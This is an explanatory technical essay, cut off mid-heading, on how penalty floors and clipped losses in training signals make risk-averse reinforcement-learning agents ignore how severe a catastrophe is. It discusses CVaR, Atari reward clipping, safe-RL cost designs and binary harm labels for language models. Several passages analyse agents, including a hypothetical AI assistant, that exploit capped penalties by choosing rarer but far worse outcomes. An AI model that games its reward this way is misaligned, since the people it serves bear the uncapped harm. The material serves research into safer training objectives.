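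The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If satisfaction runs out, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can give a vague reply that asks for more detail, a moderate answer, or an extreme, very detailed one. With one round left and a budget of 10, the averages are as follows.

| Answer | Possible rewards | True average | Clipped average |
|---|---|---|---|
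| Vague | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average, but the agent gives the extreme one because clipping turns both −20 and −100 into −10, and the extreme answer gets −10 half as often. As in the choice between A and B, the ratio of the probabilities, 2, lies between 1 and the ratio of the losses. Measured from the good outcome of 10, the losses are 30 and 110, so their ratio is about 3.7.

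Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget, the agent always takes the action with the best true average. Their proof uses a budget big enough to cover the largest possible loss in every remaining round, so the required budget falls as fewer rounds remain. A smaller budget can be enough. With one round left, the extreme answer has a clipped average of 9.5 − 0.05b for a budget b of up to 100, and the moderate answer has an average of 7 once the budget is at least 20. The agent therefore switches to the moderate answer when its budget passes 50, which is half the worst loss.

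With a small budget, the agent's choice depends on how much time is left. If many rounds remain, it has a lot of future reward to lose, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues give conditions under which it picks the action most likely to keep it going. They also show that near the end, an agent with a small enough budget picks the action with the largest expected gains and disregards the losses. Their condition for this is sufficient but far from necessary. In the last round, it requires the risky action's advantage in expected gains to be at least as large as the budget. The extreme answer's advantage over the moderate one is 0.5, so the theorem covers budgets up to 0.5, but the agent prefers the extreme answer at any budget below 50.

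The survival term does not restore any concern for severity. A disaster now makes the agent lose its future as well as its budget, but it loses the same future whether the user is slightly or enormously worse off. At a budget of 10, the moderate answer ends the conversation 10% of the time and the extreme answer 5% of the time, and if the conversation continues, either one leaves a budget of 20. The extreme answer is therefore better for the agent than the moderate one at every horizon. A longer horizon helps only by making the vague answer more attractive. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' plots of the agent's best policies, the agent abandons the risky action somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

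### Can the designer fix it by changing the rewards?

The person the agent acts for may have to bear the whole loss of 100, but the agent's own loss stops at 10. Penalizing the very bad outcome more heavily therefore has no effect. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose raising the reward for the safe alternative instead. They prove that a designer can always rule out a harmful outcome this way if some other action shares no possible outcomes with the action that causes it. The vague answer meets this condition because only it leads to the neutral outcome. In the last round, at a budget of 10, the agent chooses the vague answer if the reward for the neutral outcome is raised by more than 8.

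The paper concludes that if the vague answer were unavailable, the designer could not guarantee that an agent with a low budget avoids the worst outcome. This is too strong for the paper's own example. Only the moderate answer can lead to the milder bad outcome, so a bonus of 21 for that outcome raises its reward to 1 and the moderate answer's average to 9.1, just above the extreme answer's 9. But hardly anyone would want to deploy this solution, because it rewards the assistant for leaving users dissatisfied.

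They also suggest lengthening the horizon over which the agent plans. The safer the alternative is compared with the risky action, the less the horizon needs to be extended. This is a reasonable way to make an agent more careful to avoid the floor, but like the survival term, it gives the agent no reason to prefer a mild catastrophe to a severe one.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models available in 2025 on a small gambling problem. A player starts with $1 and has three rounds. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal chances, and the game stops if the money runs out. Starting with gold gives an expected final wealth of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver, because the player can't lose more than they have. The three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when allowed to think at length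 and silver when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver, as the theory predicts.

This is thin evidence, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues present it as an informal check, not a statistical result. Gemini's ten-round calculation doesn't apply the loss limit in the last round, so Gemini reached the predicted answer through a faulty calculation. Gold is also the option more likely to end in ruin, so the game tests whether a model will exploit a limit on its losses, not whether it will trade a frequent mild disaster for a rare severe one.

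### What happens if the assistant minimizes CVaR?

Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculate only averages for the assistant. The CVaR figures below are not in their paper, but are based on its probabilities and rewards, again with one round left and a budget of 10. The figures are rewards, so higher is better.

At α = 20%, the extreme answer's tail consists of a 5% chance of −100 and a 15% chance of 10. The true CVaR is (0.05 × (−100) + 0.15 × 10)/0.2 = −17.5. Replacing −100 with −10 raises the CVaR to 5.

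| Answer | True, α = 20% | Clipped, α = 20% | True, α = 10% | Clipped, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | −5 | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Extreme | −17.5 | 5 | −45 | 0 |

At α = 20%, a risk-averse agent with true losses would give the vague answer. Clipping the losses moves the extreme answer from last to first in the CVaR ranking, so the agent gives that one instead. At α = 10%, the agent gives the vague answer with or without clipping.

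With clipped losses, the agent switches from the vague answer to the extreme one at α = 1/9, or about 11%. For any α of at least 10%, the clipped value of the extreme answer is 10 − 1/α, which exceeds the vague answer's value of 1 only when α is above 1/9. With true losses, the vague answer is best up to α = 1/3 and the moderate answer is best beyond that, so the agent chooses wrongly whenever α is above 1/9.

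The narrower tail helps only because the vague answer is available. Without it, the agent at α = 10% has to choose between two answers with clipped values of −10 and 0. It picks the extreme answer, whose true value is −45, over one whose true value is −20. The agent therefore makes this error only when the safe option is missing or its value is too low.

Suppose the agent choosing between A and B also has an option C, which never leads to a catastrophe but loses c on every run. C's CVaR is c, clipped or not, as long as c is below 100. At α = 5%, the agent chooses C only if c is less than 20, B's clipped CVaR. If c is 30, the agent chooses B, although C has the lowest true CVaR of the three options (30, against 40 for A and 2,000 for B). In general, the agent will accept a certain loss of at most p_B M/α to avoid B, while the true losses would justify accepting up to p_B S_B/α if B were the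 only alternative.

This choice depends on α, unlike the choice between A and B. At α = 2% the agent would give up as much as 50 for C, and at α = 1% it would give up nearly 100. A designer can therefore make an agent more willing to give up ordinary performance for safety by lowering α. This is useful in tasks where the agent can slow down, ask for help or do nothing with a moderate loss of performance. It is much less useful where every action risks catastrophe, because the agent then has to choose among catastrophes that it treats as equal.

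### Equal penalties in criminal law

Economists found the same problem in the theory of punishment. Stigler (1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, argued that if minor assault and murder are both punished by death, the penalty gives someone who has decided on the assault no further reason to avoid murder. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Stigler used the term marginal deterrence for the extra deterrence that comes from punishing a larger crime more heavily. Using a formula from Gary Becker, he noted that if the fine and the chance of conviction stay fixed, an offender's expected utility rises with the amount stolen. He proposed making the expected penalty rise at least as fast as the expected gain.

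*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) later qualified this. It finds that higher penalties for more harmful acts lead people the law fails to deter to choose less harmful ones, provided that the chance of being caught is the same for every act. If the authorities can set enforcement effort separately for each act, equal penalties are optimal. A training signal that records every catastrophe at M fits the case of equal chances, so the argument for graded penalties applies to it. But the penalties need not be proportional to harm. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, find that among less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm.

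Several studies of American criminal law fit Stigler's prediction. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* uses data on US prison inmates and state penalties over 50 years and finds that steeper penalties are associated with less severe crimes. In *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, Marvell and Moody (2001) studied laws that impose very long prison terms on certain repeat offenders. They found that the laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run, and suggested that a few criminals kill victims and witnesses to avoid the longer sentences. Bansal and Troiano (2025) make a similar argument about rape laws and find that killings of wives increased after states abolished the exemption for rape within marriage.

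If that explanation is right, these killings resemble option B more closely than Stigler's thief does, because the offender does something far worse to lower the chance of a penalty already close to the maximum. But the studies compare states that changed their laws at different times, and other differences between those states could explain part of the result.

Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep Than a Lamb*, tested this more directly. She found that California's three-strikes law reduced offending but made violent crime 9 percentage points more likely among offenders facing a third strike. She compared people who committed the same crimes in a different order, assuming that any felony counts as a strike once an offender has a serious one on record. But the statute counts only serious or violent felonies as earlier strikes, so the order would not have created the sentencing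 difference her comparison relies on. Her estimate is therefore weak evidence for marginal deterrence.

For an agent with a penalty floor, the missing incentive follows from arithmetic and does not depend on how human offenders behave. Suppose that after option A's loss of 100, the agent can either stop or take a gamble with a 1% chance of recovering everything and a 99% chance of increasing the total loss to 10,000. Planning in advance to gamble lowers its catastrophe probability from 2% to 1.98% and its clipped CVaR from 40 to 39.6, so the agent chooses that plan even though the true CVaR rises from 40 to 3,960. A trader with a limit on personal losses might similarly double a losing bet.

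## Which training signals have a floor, and what do agents learn from them?

In the examples so far, the floor applied to the total loss of a run. Designers more often cap a smaller quantity, such as the penalty for a single step, so penalties from separate steps still add up.

Suppose a robot's penalty is at most 1 per step. In one episode (a single run of the task), the robot brushes against a hazard for 25 steps, doing 1 unit of harm per step. In another, one lethal collision does 1,000 units of harm in a single step.

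| Episode | True loss | Cap of 1 per step | Cap of 1 per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps of grazing | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| One lethal collision | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

The cap per episode is the penalty floor of the earlier sections, and it gives the two episodes the same penalty. The cap per step penalizes the grazing episode more than the lethal one. Suppose one policy grazes the hazard in 2% of its episodes, another has the lethal collision in 2%, and neither does any other harm. With α = 5%, their true CVaRs are 10 and 400. Under the cap per step they are 10 and 0.4, so an agent that minimizes CVaR chooses the lethal policy. Under the cap per episode both are 0.4, and the agent is indifferent.

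A cap per step therefore doesn't reduce CVaR to the probability of a catastrophic episode. CVaR still depends on how many steps carry a penalty, but not on how far any step goes past the cap. The episode's total also has a floor, usually far below the floor for a single step. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the largest possible total penalty is 1,000 times the cap, or at most 100 times the cap if each step counts 1% less than the one before.

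### Reward clipping in Atari games

The best-known cap in reinforcement learning comes from DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games using the same settings for each. The size of scores varies widely between games. Winning a point in Pong adds 1 to the score, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can add 1,600. DQN therefore clipped the reward on each step to between −1 and 1, so eating a ghost counted for no more than eating a pellet.

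*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that clipping makes an agent maximize how often it scores instead of how much. The paper calls this a good heuristic for Atari but not for other domains. DQN's designers clipped rewards because larger rewards produce larger changes to the network, and a step size that suits one game can ruin learning in another. The typical size of these changes varied across games by a factor of more than a million without clipping, and still by a factor of nearly 10,000 with it.

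Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that the network is learning to predict, and trains the network on

(Y − μ)/σ,

where Y is the original value. Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art also adjusts the last layer of the network so that its existing predictions stay the same. This brought the variation in the size of the changes down to a factor of less than 100.

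Pop-Art also bounds its normalized values, which cannot exceed 100 in size if it updates μ and σ with a step size of 1/10,000. The agent can still recover the original value by multiplying by σ and adding μ, whereas DQN clips a reward of 1,600 to 1 and permanently loses its size.

The effect on scores varied enormously between games:

| Game | With clipping | With Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 |
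| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 |

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent went straight for the mothership, which is worth many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored it, shot at anything that moved, and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that this result is partly because both agents plan only about a dozen seconds ahead.

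These results show that a cap can change what an agent does, not only the rewards it receives. The scores are less conclusive than the behaviour, because the Pop-Art agents also dropped a second kind of clipping, applied to prediction errors. More importantly for tail risk, the behaviours the paper describes all involve capped gains. The same arithmetic applies to capped losses, but these behaviours are not evidence of how an agent treats disasters. The closest case may be Skiing, where every score is negative. The clipped agent did better there, scoring −9,022 against the Pop-Art agent's −13,585, but the scores alone don't show why.

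In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm. They note that if every nonzero reward is greater than 1, clipping amounts to maximizing the frequency of positive rewards. Agents that learned from raw rewards did very badly. Clipping still did significantly better than Pop-Art overall, although Pop-Art scored much higher in several games, including Centipede, where agents trained with clipping got stuck in poor strategies. They suspect that pursuing frequent rewards is a good way to learn many Atari games.

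They also ran their agents on 28 simulated control tasks without retuning. An agent with Pop-Art and several other adaptive parts did much better there than one with the usual Atari shortcuts. This result isn't evidence against the cap, because clipping doesn't change rewards in those tasks, which lie between 0 and 1.

### Binary costs in safe reinforcement learning

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually keep harm separate from reward. The environment returns a cost at each step, and the agent must maximize reward while keeping its average total cost below a limit. OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) popularized this setup, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended it with more robots and tasks. Its robots incur costs for entering hazardous areas, touching pillars, knocking over vases or moving too fast, and the usual limit is 25 per episode.

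In the speed-limit tasks, agents that ignored costs reached total costs of 944 with a simulated ant and 960 with a humanoid. The ant's episodes last 1,000 steps, so its total is about what you would expect if nearly every step broke the limit and each violation added 1.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark built to run on graphics processors, gives the formulas explicitly. It has eight tasks, and only some of their costs are binary.

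| Task | Cost on each step |
|---|---|
| Velocity | Fixed amount if the robot exceeds the speed limit |
| Lift | Fixed amount for each restricted foot on the floor |
| Reach | Fixed amount for each hazard the arm overlaps |
| Circle | Fixed amount outside the boundary, plus any hazard cost |
| Goal and Push | Fixed amount for each solid obstacle touched or cubic hazard entered; in a cylindrical hazard, an amount that grows towards the centre |
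| Height | Grows with height above the limit |
| Pathway | Grows with the square of how deep a foot goes into a hazard, plus a fixed amount for a fall |

On the easiest level of Velocity, the ant's speed limit is 2.62 metres per second. An ant moving at 2.7 receives the same penalty as one moving at 5.4. Tomilin and colleagues provide an optional version in which the penalty is proportional to the excess speed, so the faster ant's penalty would be about 35 times as large.

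Some of the graded costs also have a cap. In a cylindrical hazard of radius r, the cost at distance d from the centre is a constant times 1 − d/r, so it rises from zero at the edge to a maximum equal to the constant at the centre. The cost is higher for a deep entry than for a shallow one, but it is the same for two equally deep entries even if one causes minor damage and the other destroys the robot. The formula for Height has no maximum.

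The benchmark counts a policy as safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25. If each violation costs 1, a policy with 24 violent collisions per episode passes, while one that moves slightly too fast for 26 steps per episode fails. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate only average total cost, but CVaR would not fix this problem, because with binary costs it would pick out the episodes with the most violations, which may not be the episodes with the worst violations.

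The published results don't show how the information missing from the signal affects behaviour. Comparing the binary tasks with the graded ones doesn't help much, because the tasks differ in many other ways, and on the easiest level even an agent that ignores costs stays within the limit on Height and Pathway. A much better test would be to train the same robot under both versions of the Velocity cost and measure how far it exceeds the limit.

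### Penalties that end the episode

A crash often ends the episode, sometimes with a fixed penalty. In CRAX, the episode ends for a robot that can lose its balance when its torso leaves a permitted range of heights or angles. A fall in Pathway adds a fixed cost. Developers of Atari agents have often ended the training episode whenever the agent loses a life, though Hessel and colleagues chose not to.

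If a crash ends the episode, a cap on the loss per step is nearly a cap on the loss per episode, because a crash can happen only once. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps, and a crash brings a penalty of 1,000 and ends the run. Compared with a full run, crashing after step 10 loses 1,090 and crashing after step 90 loses 1,010. An agent that minimizes CVaR will mostly minimize the probability of crashing, with a slight preference for crashing late and no preference for crashes that do less damage.

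Without a penalty, the loss is only the reward the agent gives up, which is 90 for the early crash and 10 for the late one. How strongly the agent avoids a crash then depends on how much it still had to gain. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found this survival term in agents with a limited budget.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a softer form of termination. After a violation of size c, the agent continues with probability

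exp(−λc),

where λ sets how strict the rule is. The training objective multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by this probability. In their experiments with simulated human walking, λ rises to 0.2. At that value, the agent continues with a probability of 82% after a violation of size 1, 14% after one of size 10, and about 0.005% after one of size 50.

The size of a violation therefore matters only when the violation is small. A violation of size 50 already removes practically all the reward the agent could lose, so one of size 5,000 is hardly any worse for the agent. The reward has a floor, which it approaches gradually as violations get larger.

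Milosevic and colleagues prove that the probability of survival can stay fixed while the expected total cost grows without limit. With λ = 0.2, a policy that has a 1% chance of a total violation of 100 and no violations otherwise has a survival probability of almost exactly 0.99. If the violation is 10,000 instead, the survival probability is still almost exactly 0.99, but the expected total cost rises from 1 to 100.

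Two algorithms of this kind, tested on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, caused far fewer violations than an unconstrained agent and kept competitive rewards. In a task where a car has to press buttons, however, one of them either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward, depending on λ. In a navigation task, neither met the limit after a million steps, though one did after three million. So replacing a sum of costs with a chance of survival can change which policies an agent finds. But these experiments compare two ways of combining violations over time, and they don't test whether the agents made individual accidents worse.

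### Experiments with rare fixed penalties

Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, trained agents to minimize CVaR when penalties are rare and all the same size. Their motivating example is a speeding car that usually arrives sooner but occasionally skids. In their illustration, each of 50 steps has the same small chance of failure, and every failure carries a penalty of 100.

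The total loss is then 100 times the number of failures. At α = 5%, the CVaR is about 231 if the chance of failure per step is 1%, and about 157 if it is 0.5%. The earlier dominance argument applies here too, with this chance in place of the chance of catastrophe per episode.

The main experiments used three simulated robots. Whenever a robot's speed or angle passed a threshold, there was a 5% chance that a fixed penalty would be subtracted from the training signal. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the penalty was 50 and the threshold was a speed of 2.5. A runner at 2.6 would face the same chance of the same penalty as a runner at 10.

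The new method, EVAC, fits a standard statistical model of extreme values to the worst 4% of predicted outcomes. Somavaji NS and colleagues compared it with three existing risk-averse methods. They define the failure rate as the share of steps past the threshold, whether or not a penalty followed. Their mean overshoot is meant to measure how far past the threshold the robot went.

| Robot | Failure rate, EVAC | Failure rate, other methods | Overshoot, EVAC | Overshoot, other methods |
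|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 16.6–41.3% | 0.11 | 0.32–0.52 |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11.1–56.2% | 0.04 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 14.8–20.2% | 0.41 | 0.17–0.21 |

EVAC had the fewest failures every time, but on Walker2d its overshoot was about twice that of the other methods. This looks like a trade of frequent mild failures for rare severe ones.

This reading depends on which steps the overshoot is averaged over. The 0.41 reported for Walker2d is probably an average over the failures alone, which fits the paper's written description. The printed formula takes the absolute distance from the threshold, so an average over every step would also count steps safely below it. In Walker2d the threshold is an angle of 0.2 and episodes normally end at an angle of 1, so a safe step adds at most 0.2 and a step past the threshold normally adds at most 0.8. With 3% of steps past the threshold,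 the average over all steps could not be much above 0.22.

Even so, EVAC's failures on Walker2d were five to seven times rarer, and their overshoot was only about twice as large. If harm is proportional to the overshoot, EVAC still did the least harm there. The ranking would reverse only if harm grew much faster, roughly with the cube of the overshoot. On the other two robots, failures became both rarer and milder.

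Another test on HalfCheetah varied the probability that a failure was penalized. As that probability rose from 3% to 10%, EVAC's failure rate fell from 6.4% to 1.1%, while its overshoot stayed between 0.09 and 0.11. One would expect this from a signal that penalizes failures more on average but doesn't penalize deep failures more than shallow ones. But one of the older methods reduced its overshoot from 0.85 to 0.32 over the same range, perhaps because an agent that runs more slowly in general also exceeds the limit by less.

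Somavaji NS and colleagues also tried giving each step past the threshold a random penalty, typically around 1 instead of 50. The penalty's size did not depend on how far past the threshold the robot had gone, so this did not test graded severity. A tiny excess could bring a larger penalty than a huge one, so the agent still had no direct reason to prefer the tiny excess.

EVAC again failed least often on HalfCheetah, on 0.9% of steps, but it had the lowest CVaR of the four methods, at 116. CVaR is measured in reward here, so higher is better. The method with the best CVaR, 210, failed on 12.2% of steps. Failure rates are therefore a poor substitute for CVaR even in this experiment, because CVaR also falls when a cautious agent gives up ordinary reward.

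These experiments compare learning methods under the same signal, with five trained agents per method in the main tests. They show that agents can learn to avoid rare fixed penalties, and the Walker2d result shows that frequency and depth need not improve together. None of the experiments compares a fixed penalty with one that grows with the overshoot, so they cannot show that the cap caused the difference.

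### Harmful or harmless labels for language models

Safety evaluations of language models often record only whether each response is harmful. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Measures called "tail risk" can have the same limitation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the term for the probability of a harmful output (p in the notation here), not for an average over the worst outcomes.

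Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, measured how much such a label leaves out. With content filters switched off, the Microsoft researchers collected 1,250 responses from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 to prompts written by trained annotators. Annotators rated the severity of each prompt and response as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

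They rated 141 responses as harmful, which gives a binary rate of 11.3%. Of these, 95 were rated low, 39 medium and 7 high. The rate would be the same if all 141 had been rated high. How much this matters depends on how much worse a high rating is than a low one. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, the seven high responses account for 59% of the total harm, although they make up 5% of the harmful responses.

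For these ratings, CVaR at α = 5% is the average severity of the worst 62.5 responses. If safe counts as 0 and the three harmful levels as 1, 2 and 3, the CVaR is about 1.85. Changing the seven high responses to low ones would reduce it to about 1.62. With a binary label, every response in the tail counts as 1, so the CVaR is 1 before and after the change.

A binary rate also hides how the severity of each response compares with that of its prompt. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36%, and more severe in 3%. Of the 40 responses that were more severe, 32 followed prompts that the annotators had rated as safe, and most of those 32 were low in severity. All seven high-severity responses followed harmful prompts. A filter that checks only the prompts would therefore miss many harmful responses but none of the most severe ones in this sample.

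The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and severity level, so these percentages do not estimate how often ordinary users see harmful answers. A developer who used the binary label as a penalty would give all 141 responses the same loss. The study did not train a model this way, so it does not show that a model would learn to give fewer but more severe harmful answers.

Recording severity instead is difficult even when the levels are defined. Hu, Wei and Atluri asked GPT-5 to grade the responses using Microsoft's public definitions, and compared its ratings in each category with the annotators'. GPT-5 missed 76 of about 146 harmful ratings and put 20 of the remaining 70 or so at the wrong level. It also raised 233 false alarms, often because a response discussed a harmful subject to explain it or advise against it.

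## What happens to learning when the floor fills the tail?

With a penalty floor, the standard training method for CVaR stops changing the policy once more than a share α of the agent's runs end in catastrophe, so the agent keeps failing as often as before.

### How a CVaR policy gradient works

A policy gradient method runs the current policy many times, then adjusts it to make the actions from bad runs less likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor adapted this approach to CVaR in 2015. Their method runs N episodes, keeps the αN with the largest losses and ignores the rest. It weights each kept episode by the distance between its loss Lᵢ and v, the smallest loss among those kept, which serves as an estimate of VaR. Written for losses, the estimated gradient is

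(1/(αN)) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − v) Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ).

The first sum runs over the kept episodes and the second over the steps of each episode. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises that probability fastest. The agent changes its parameters in the opposite direction, so the actions in the worst episodes become less likely.

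Suppose only catastrophes cause any loss, and M = 100. With 1,000 episodes and α = 5%, the method keeps 50 episodes. If p is 3%, about 30 of them are catastrophes and the other 20 have a loss of 0. Then v is 0, each catastrophe has a weight of 100, and the agent learns to avoid whatever it did in those 30 episodes.

If p is 8%, about 80 episodes end in catastrophe, so all 50 kept episodes have a loss of 100. That makes v 100 as well, so every distance is zero and so is the gradient. The policy therefore stays the same, even though the batch contained both catastrophes and harmless episodes. The next batch comes from the same policy and almost certainly has the same result. Variation in the ordinary losses would not help, because none of those episodes would be among the 50.

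The gradient estimate is zero because CVaR itself is flat when the floor fills the tail, not because of an estimation error. Subtracting a value other than v would produce an update, but *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) points out that the estimate's bias can then be arbitrarily large.

The agent can still get a signal if a batch happens to contain fewer than 50 catastrophes. With p at 8%, this happens in fewer than one batch in 10,000. Larger batches make it rarer. When batches have only 100 episodes, of which the method keeps five, about 9% give a signal. Greenberg and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of getting a signal, and this limit shrinks exponentially as the batch grows. In their example, 25% of episodes share the worst result, α is 5% and each batch has 400 episodes. The chance of getting any signal in a million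 updates is then below one in ten million.

The learning signal disappears when catastrophes are most common, which is often early in training. A smaller α makes this more likely. For example, an agent that causes a catastrophe 3% of the time can learn at α = 5% but not at α = 1%. Lowering α makes a trained agent more cautious, but it can also prevent an agent from ever learning to be safe.

### What other learners receive

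Risk-neutral and entropic learners both use all 1,000 episodes, so they can compare the 80 catastrophes with the 920 harmless runs. The table shows how much each measure improves if the agent reduces p from 8% to 7%.

| Measure | p = 8% | p = 7% | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| CVaR (α = 5%) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Entropic risk (θ = 0.05) | 50.98 | 48.53 | 2.45 |
| Entropic risk (θ = 0.5) | 94.95 | 94.68 | 0.27 |
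| Entropic risk (θ = 5) | 99.49 | 99.47 | 0.03 |

Entropic risk always ranks the safer policy first, but the difference between the two policies' risk values shrinks as θ grows. Once θM is large, the difference is close to log(8/7)/θ, so multiplying θ by ten divides it by about ten. An optimizer that rescales its steps can compensate for a small difference but can't learn from a difference of zero.

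When only catastrophes cause losses, the risk-neutral learner minimizes the same p as the CVaR learner and always has a learning signal. CVaR is worth using only if the losses in the tail differ in size.

### Starting with a looser risk level

Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem. In most of their test tasks, the flat tail comes from a time limit, and the losses from risky actions vary. Their results therefore show whether a learner can escape a flat tail, but not how it behaves when catastrophes have a capped penalty.

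Greenberg and colleagues' main example is the Guarded Maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. A short path passes a guard, who is present in 20% of episodes and takes a random number of points, averaging 32. A longer path avoids the guard and has the best CVaR at α = 5%.

Under the standard method, the agent first learned to avoid the guard. At one stage it took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but none of those were among the worst 5%, so the method did not learn from them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". After about ten updates, in most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes. Each of these scored exactly −32, so the gradient was zero. The Adam optimizer carries over part of its earlier updates, but this did not help because those updates had led the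 agent to this behavior.

The first part of their remedy is a schedule that starts with α = 1, which is ordinary averaging, and lowers it steadily to the target over the first 80% of training. In the example with p = 8%, a temporary α of 20% would keep 200 episodes, only 80 of them catastrophes, and the gradient would be nonzero again. The agent has to reduce p faster than the schedule reduces α. If no available policy has a p below the final α, the gradient vanishes again at the end.

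The second part generates more episodes under difficult conditions, such as a guard who is present more often, and reweights them to correct for the change. The agent needed both parts in the maze. With the schedule alone, it learned the short path, and with the sampling alone, it got stuck like the standard method. The scores below are rewards, so higher is better.

| Method | Average | CVaR (α = 5%) |
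|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Schedule and sampling combined | 2 | −7 |

The combined method also reduced the CVaR of costs by 28% in a driving task and, compared with the standard CVaR method, by 17% in a server allocation task. Both tasks used α = 1%.

Under a penalty floor, the schedule would restore learning about p but not about severity. The sampling searches for conditions that push losses past a threshold, regardless of how far. With a floor, it would favor the conditions that cause catastrophes most often, which could draw samples away from rarer conditions that cause much worse ones. The driving task already has a penalty of this kind, since it deducts 5 points for each time step in which colliding cars overlap, however hard the impact.

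### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

The sampling method requires control over the simulator, which designers often lack. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, instead combine two policies:

π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πₙ(a | s).

Here πₙ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the weight on π′ in situation s. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w. The risk-neutral policy can learn from every stored episode, and it draws the agent towards good outcomes, so fewer episodes end with the same bad result.

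In a similar maze with α = 10%, the standard method's gradient was zero most of the time. The mixture, with a precomputed risk-neutral policy, learned the safer path. Two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, stayed near their starting points under the standard method but learned to move away from a region with noisy rewards under the mixture. In Greenberg and colleagues' driving task, the mixture beat the standard method but did slightly worse than the combination of scheduling and sampling.

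With a penalty floor, the risk-neutral policy would learn to reduce pM, which means reducing p because M is fixed. This could bring p below α and restart the CVaR gradient, but neither policy would learn anything about severity. The method also depends on the risk-neutral and risk-averse policies agreeing in most situations. It is a less natural choice if a risk-neutral agent would rush through a dangerous area that a risk-averse one would avoid.

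### Capping the good outcomes

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) also uses every episode, but it caps the good outcomes. In terms of losses, it raises every loss below some level c to c, then minimizes the average. A penalty floor instead lowers the largest losses to a common level.

Mead and colleagues prove that if c equals the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, then any policy that minimizes this average also has the best CVaR. This follows from the reserve formula for CVaR. Once the reserve t is fixed at its best value, only the expected loss beyond t is left to minimize, and this equals the average of max(L, t) minus the constant t.

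Now add a penalty floor. If only catastrophes cause losses, each harmless run counts as c and each catastrophe counts as M, so the average is

c + p(M − c).

With M = 100 and c = 20, this is 26.4 when p is 8% and 25.6 when p is 7%, so the agent gets a signal about p even though p is above α.

Nobody knows the right c in advance, so Mead and colleagues estimate it from the current policy's VaR. At p = 8% that VaR is 100, so every run would count as 100 and the signal would vanish again. They prevent this by capping c, often slightly below the loss from doing nothing.

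In a harder Guarded Maze, where the agent loses a point for every step, Return Capping found the best path in all six training runs. A stronger version of the standard method, built on the widely used PPO algorithm, found it in two of six, and the original version never reached the target in its six runs. But Return Capping can be sensitive to the limit on c. In both mazes, setting the limit to the theoretically correct value led the agent to the risky short path. In a lunar landing task, the limit based on doing nothing did not work consistently, so the experiment used one based on a risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to learn.

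Return Capping leaves the worst returns unchanged, so an agent trained on true losses can still learn which disasters are worse. If the training signal has already replaced those losses with the same penalty M, the method restores learning only about p, the probability of catastrophe.

### Adding quantile gradients

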